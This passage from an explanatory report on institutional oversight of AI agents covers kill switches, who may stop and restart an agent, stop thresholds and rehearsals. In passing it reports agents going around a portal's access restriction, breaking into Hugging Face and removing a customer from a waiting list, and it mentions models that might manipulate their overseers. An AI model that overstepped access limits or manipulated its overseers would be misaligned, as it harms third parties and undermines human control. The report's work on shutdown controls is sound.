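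Together, a monitored address and a list like this could have saved at most five and a half days out of 88. Better monitoring of the portal could have saved far more, because the agency could in theory have noticed the intrusion on 19 June. Albanese asked investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. But it is expensive to watch every minor website closely enough to catch an intruder who visits once and takes little, and a sensible security team would protect the payment systems first.

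Retiring the portal would have prevented the intrusion. It was an old system, and the government already had a better-protected platform for public statistics, data.gov.au. Information Age reported in September that Gallagher had asked for the portal's data to be moved there. On the day of the announcement, National Herald reported her as saying that the portal had closed and its data had already moved to more secure systems. If the move took only days under pressure, it was probably practical before June. The advisory in May had also told agencies to deal with their outdated systems, although they had only a few weeks to act before the agent arrived.

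Publishing the statistics openly in a machine-readable form might also have left an agent looking for data on medicine spending with no reason to go around a restriction. Most of what the portal held was harmless, and the government later released the information the agent had taken.

Agencies understandably keep old systems because users depend on them, replacing them costs money, and the benefit is that an incident doesn't happen. Under most of the charters described earlier, a statistics website is outside an AI committee's remit. The committee could still ask the CISO once a year for a list of old, public-facing systems, with a date for closing each one or a named person who accepts the risk of keeping it.

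## Who can stop an agent before the committee meets?

A named staff member can stop an agent long before the committee meets, if the institution has given that person the authority and the technical means to do so. Most of the charters described so far provide neither. Stanford University has published unusually detailed rules on the technical means, but they don't fully specify how long an agent should stay off or who may turn it back on.

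### Stanford's AI Security Framework

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* applies to AI systems that use health information, other high-risk data, or the university's administrative data, such as admissions and financial records. The university wanted to match oversight to risk so that reviews would not delay every project. Anyone who wants to deploy a system therefore starts with a self-service checklist. For a low- or moderate-risk system built on approved tools, that person certifies the answers and can switch the system on immediately. A high-risk system, or one from an outside supplier that the university has not approved, also needs a data risk assessment by the privacy and information security offices.

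The framework divides agents into three categories, each with an accountable party. The examples below come from a companion page, Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*.

| Category | Acts for | Example | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person, under that person's own login | A writing assistant | The user who deployed it |
| Internal workflow | A department or service | A tool that sorts IT requests | Service or business owner |
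| External-facing | The university, in its dealings with outsiders | An admissions chatbot | Service or business owner, or organisation leader |

When one agent calls another, the controls of the higher category apply to the whole chain, so staff can't avoid the stricter rules by having a personal assistant pass its messages to a public-facing agent.

The admissions agent from the earlier sections would be external-facing, because it writes to applicants, and high-risk, because it changes student records. It would need a data risk assessment. The companion page also recommends that external-facing agents have a named on-call owner, and that a human approve external communications and changes to official records. If the admissions office followed that advice, a clerk would have to approve each letter.

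The framework requires a kill switch test when an agent of any category goes into service. The switch depends on the agent's identity, which is the account it uses to reach other systems. The agent's owner or the information security office must be able to revoke that identity "in a single action". The office can therefore stop the agent even if its owner, such as the director of admissions, is unavailable or wants to keep it running.

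Individual agents are an awkward exception because they run under the user's own login. Revoking that login to stop a staff member's writing assistant could also lock her out of her email, so a security officer might hesitate to do it.

The two Stanford pages also differ on which systems need a tested kill switch. The companion page lists one only among the measures for high-risk systems, so someone who relied on that page could deploy a moderate-risk agent without checking that anyone can stop it.

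Stanford University describes the framework as "not a policy or a mandate", although much of the text is worded as requirements. The framework relies on existing rules for enforcement. For example, staff who certify a system inaccurately face the university's ordinary disciplinary standards. If the director of admissions challenged a decision to revoke her agent's identity, the security office would probably have to cite the university's general security rules as its authority. The framework does not change research ethics review, so the ethics board keeps its authority over studies that use an agent.

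The framework sets no time limit on a stop. The closest it comes to a restart rule is requiring a system to go back to pre-deployment review after an incident reveals a previously unknown risk. If the risk was already known, the owner could apparently switch the agent back on without asking anyone.

### How revoking an identity stops an agent

In the admissions case, a stop would work like this:

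1. Whenever the agent asks the mail server to send a letter, it presents a credential, a kind of digital pass.
2. The security officer revokes the identity behind that credential.
3. The mail server checks the agent's next request, finds that the credential is no longer valid and refuses to send the letter.
4. The agent's program may keep running, but it can no longer write to applicants.

The third step can fail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other agencies, warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up can keep acting on an outdated one. The agencies recommend checking every request. Even then, the mail server may hold letters it accepted before the stop, and someone would have to delete those separately.

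Some agents also create sub-agents to do part of the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal controls under which revoking an agent's credential would also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Researchers are still working on the further problem of tasks that are already running, for example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026).

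Suspending an agent instead of deleting it preserves the records that investigators need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. But leaving a compromised agent suspended permanently isn't safe. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity may keep its registration and the trust of other systems, which makes it a dormant threat until someone removes it completely. The security officer could therefore suspend the admissions agent on Friday and let the committee decide whether to retire it.

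### Who may stop an agent, for how long, and who restarts it

An institution can combine these controls with a short written delegation of authority. The deadlines below are examples.

1. Named people may stop an agent at once if they reasonably suspect a fault. In the admissions case, they might be the director, her deputy and the security officer on duty.
2. Someone reviews every stop by a fixed deadline, such as noon on the next working day.
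3. Longer stops need more senior approval, for example from the chief information officer after three days and from the committee after a month.
4. Restarting the agent requires a recorded decision that covers what went wrong, what has changed and who accepts the remaining risk.

For the second rule, an institution has to choose between a deadline for review and an automatic expiry. Automatic expiry, which Perez recommends for government orders, prevents a forgotten stop from becoming permanent. But if the admissions agent's suspension expired on Sunday night because nobody had reviewed it, the false letters would resume, so it is safer to keep the agent off and pass a missed review to someone more senior. A service that people depend on may need automatic expiry, or at least a reviewer who works weekends.

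The fourth rule should make it easy to recover from a false alarm. If the security officer finds within ten minutes that the alert was a mistake, she should be able to restart the agent herself and write a two-line note. After a real fault, someone other than the system owner should agree to the restart, because the owner has a strong interest in getting the agent running again. The agent could also return with fewer permissions at first, which fits the six agencies' advice to increase access and autonomy in stages.

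*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest published version of a system in which longer pauses need increasingly senior approval. It concerns a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff could halt the training of a model by asking one designated contact, who would carry out the order. A written justification might follow within the hour, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. To resume, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.

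A university doesn't need a board vote and a safety case every time it restarts an admissions agent, but having a single contact is worth copying because a worried clerk would need only one phone number. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate the post among senior staff and keep the person on duty away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. That separation seems excessive for an office agent.

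Official guidance on incident response covers parts of the design. In the guide by Nelson and colleagues, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that everyone with a role in incident response have the authority to carry it out. Policies usually specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they should include criteria for choosing a response. The six agencies' guidance focuses on mechanisms, such as interrupting an agent during a task and testing response procedures.

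| Source | Who may stop a system | Time limit or review | Longer stops | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Owner or information security office | Not stated | Not stated | New review if the incident revealed an unknown risk |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical staff member, through one contact | Justification within about an hour | Increasingly senior approval | Board, after a safety case |
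| NIST | Roles named in the institution's policy | Planned duration for containment | Leadership may decide on critical services | Institution's own guidelines |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

An institution that followed only the six agencies' guidance could have an effective kill switch but nobody clearly authorized to use it. Technical advice written for many countries and industries can reasonably leave that question open, but each institution has to decide who may use the switch.

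Software can also be the first to stop an agent. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But an automatic rule, like the limit on closed files suggested for the benefits agent, only works for faults its designers anticipated. If the admissions agent sent false letters at its normal pace, it would not exceed any such limit, and a person would still have to notice the error.

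### Has anyone rehearsed a stop?

No university or public agency appears to have published the results of an exercise in which it stopped one of its own working agents. Stanford University comes closest by requiring a test of the kill switch when an agent is activated, but its list of checks for agents in use doesn't include repeating the test. A switch that worked at activation may fail after a supplier changes the software.

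In June 2024, CISA led a four-hour tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry discussed their response to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing a simulated crisis. Such exercises can show that two people each expect the other to give the order, but they don't test whether a mail server will refuse a revoked credential.

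A better model for rehearsing notification is CRITIC, the US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that CRITIC began in 1959 and in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. A university could set a similar target for getting a complaint from the help desk to the person with the kill switch.

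The admissions office could rehearse a live stop without much difficulty. It could choose a quiet hour, have the duty officer revoke the agent's identity without warning the technical team, and count how many letters went out after the order. The officer would also need a written playbook. Portland State University's course page *Incident Response* lists questions that a good playbook answers, including what evidence to preserve before acting, who decides to take a system offline, and what must be true before recovery is complete. The last question is easy to neglect because staff are keen to get the service running again.

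### When is an alert strong enough?

A duty officer who waits for proof will usually act too late, but one who stops the agent at every odd message will make it useless. A simple rule can help. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is, and *C* the cost per hour of having the agent off. Leaving the agent on causes an expected harm of *pH* per hour, so the officer should stop it if

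*pH* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose *H* is $50,000 and *C* is $4,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real institution.

| Chance that the alert is real | Expected harm per hour | Cost per hour of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10,000 | $4,000 | Stop |
| 8% | $4,000 | $4,000 | Break even |
| 5% | $2,500 | $4,000 | Leave on and keep checking |

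The admissions agent sends a letter every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, so $50,000 of harm in an hour would be about $140 per false letter. The rule includes the cost of stopping the agent whether or not it is faulty, because clerks have to cover its work either way. If the chance of a fault is one in five, stopping is therefore justified only when the harm from a faulty agent would be more than five times that cost. The earlier calculation set the threshold at four times the cost because it included the lost work only if the agent was sound.

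The security office can keep a record of past alerts so that the officer on duty on a Friday night doesn't have to estimate *p* from scratch. If 8 of the last 40 complaints about wrongly closed files were real, the next one has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being real, and the officer should stop the agent. If only 2 of the last 40 alarms about unusual traffic were real, the officer should leave the agent on and investigate. A new agent has no such record, so the committee would have to start with a cautious guess.

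When the chance of a real problem is 20 per cent, four out of five stops will be false alarms. An officer who has to apologise for each one will soon start waiting until they are certain. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota's factories, where any worker who suspects a problem may pull a cord that stops the production line. This only works if managers treat false alarms as a normal part of the work.

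Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for stopping an agent, because a single action may do more damage than many hours of ordinary errors. Suppose an alert has a 5 per cent chance of being real and takes two hours to check. Stopping the agent for that time costs $8,000. If the alert is real, leaving the agent on would cause $100,000 of ordinary harm over the two hours. The expected harm is therefore 5 per cent of $100,000, or $5,000, so the officer would leave it on. If a faulty agent would also delete records that cost $200,000 to reconstruct, the expected harm rises to 5 per cent of $300,000, or $15,000, and the officer should stop the agent.

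The threshold for stopping an agent is higher when it runs an essential service. If each hour without a benefits agent costs $15,000 because claimants go unpaid, a full stop is justified only if the chance of a fault exceeds 30 per cent. The office may instead be able to withdraw just the agent's permission to close files. If this removed 90 per cent of the harm and cost $1,000 an hour, it would be justified at any chance of a fault above about 2 per cent. Stopping the agent and leaving it on can both cause irreversible harm, since a claimant may lose her home after a missed payment or a wrongly closed file.

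The rule's main weakness is that the admissions office pays for the extra clerks while applicants suffer from the false letters, so a system owner may well exaggerate *C* and underestimate *H*. This is a good reason for the committee, preferably with students on it, to agree on both figures before the agent goes into service.

### Objections to emergency stops

Even an immediate stop may come too late if the agent has already done something that nobody can undo. In one case ASD describes, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and then could not put the customer back.

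The usual answer is to require approval before such actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for irreversible or high-value transactions, along with cancellation periods during which people can contest or undo a commitment. The admissions office could hold each letter for an hour before sending it, so that stopping the agent would also stop the last 360 letters. But cancellation depends on how quickly people react, and a clerk who has to approve hundreds of letters a day may stop reading them. The office also has to know in advance which actions are irreversible, but the waiting-list agent completed its task in a way its user had not expected.

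The kill switch may also not stop a supplier's agent. A university can revoke the access it gave the agent, but the agent may keep running on the supplier's computers with data it has already copied. Stanford University lists the identity of such agents as an open issue because it needs records that distinguish the supplier platform's own actions from those it takes on the university's behalf. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there may be no single machine to unplug.

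A contract can cover much of this. NIST recommends that contracts define a service provider's authority to act for the institution, which may include deactivating a service immediately to contain an incident. The provider may also notice a problem first, because it can compare events across all its customers. A university could require the provider to answer emergency calls at any hour and to confirm when its agent has stopped. But a small college may lack the bargaining power to get those terms, and no contract covers an outside agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. For such cases, Perez proposes letting governments order companies that host models or carry agents' requests to interrupt specified activity. The orders would have to limit disruption to other users and allow prompt review.

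A more ordinary problem is that stopping an agent can interrupt services. Switching one off carelessly can cause outages and security problems, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. An agent stopped partway through an update might leave an applicant's record open in one system and closed in another. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing an agent's permissions instead of revoking them when a full stop would cause significant loss, and the six agencies recommend designs that keep some functions working when others fail. A plan for doing the work by hand, like the one in Georgia Tech's draft policy, would also help.

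These measures depend on people who can still do the work. After two years with an agent, the admissions office may have fewer clerks, and those who remain may never have processed a file without it. Stopping the agent then becomes more disruptive every year, so the rule above justifies fewer stops even if the agent is no safer. An institution could slow this by having clerks process some files themselves every week, but it would give up some of the savings it adopted the agent for.

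The last objection is that if a security office can stop any agent immediately, its unelected specialists could in effect overrule a decision that a representative committee spent months discussing. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a related worry that someone might claim a safety concern to sabotage a project, although she expects requiring senior approval after an hour to reduce that risk.

Under this design, security staff could stop an agent temporarily but could not retire it, and they would have to justify the stop to someone else by a deadline. The committee would set the thresholds beforehand and receive a list of every stop and restart. Michigan State University divides the power to halt research studies in much the same way.

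The power to stop an agent temporarily can have lasting effects. If a security office stopped a professor's teaching agent every few weeks, she might give up on it even though the committee had never voted against it. A limit on repeated stops for the same reason would help, but the security office also writes most of the records that the committee would use to judge whether a stop was justified. If the duty officer read a complaint on Friday night and left the agent running, the committee wouldn't find out unless the officer had to record decisions not to act as well as stops.
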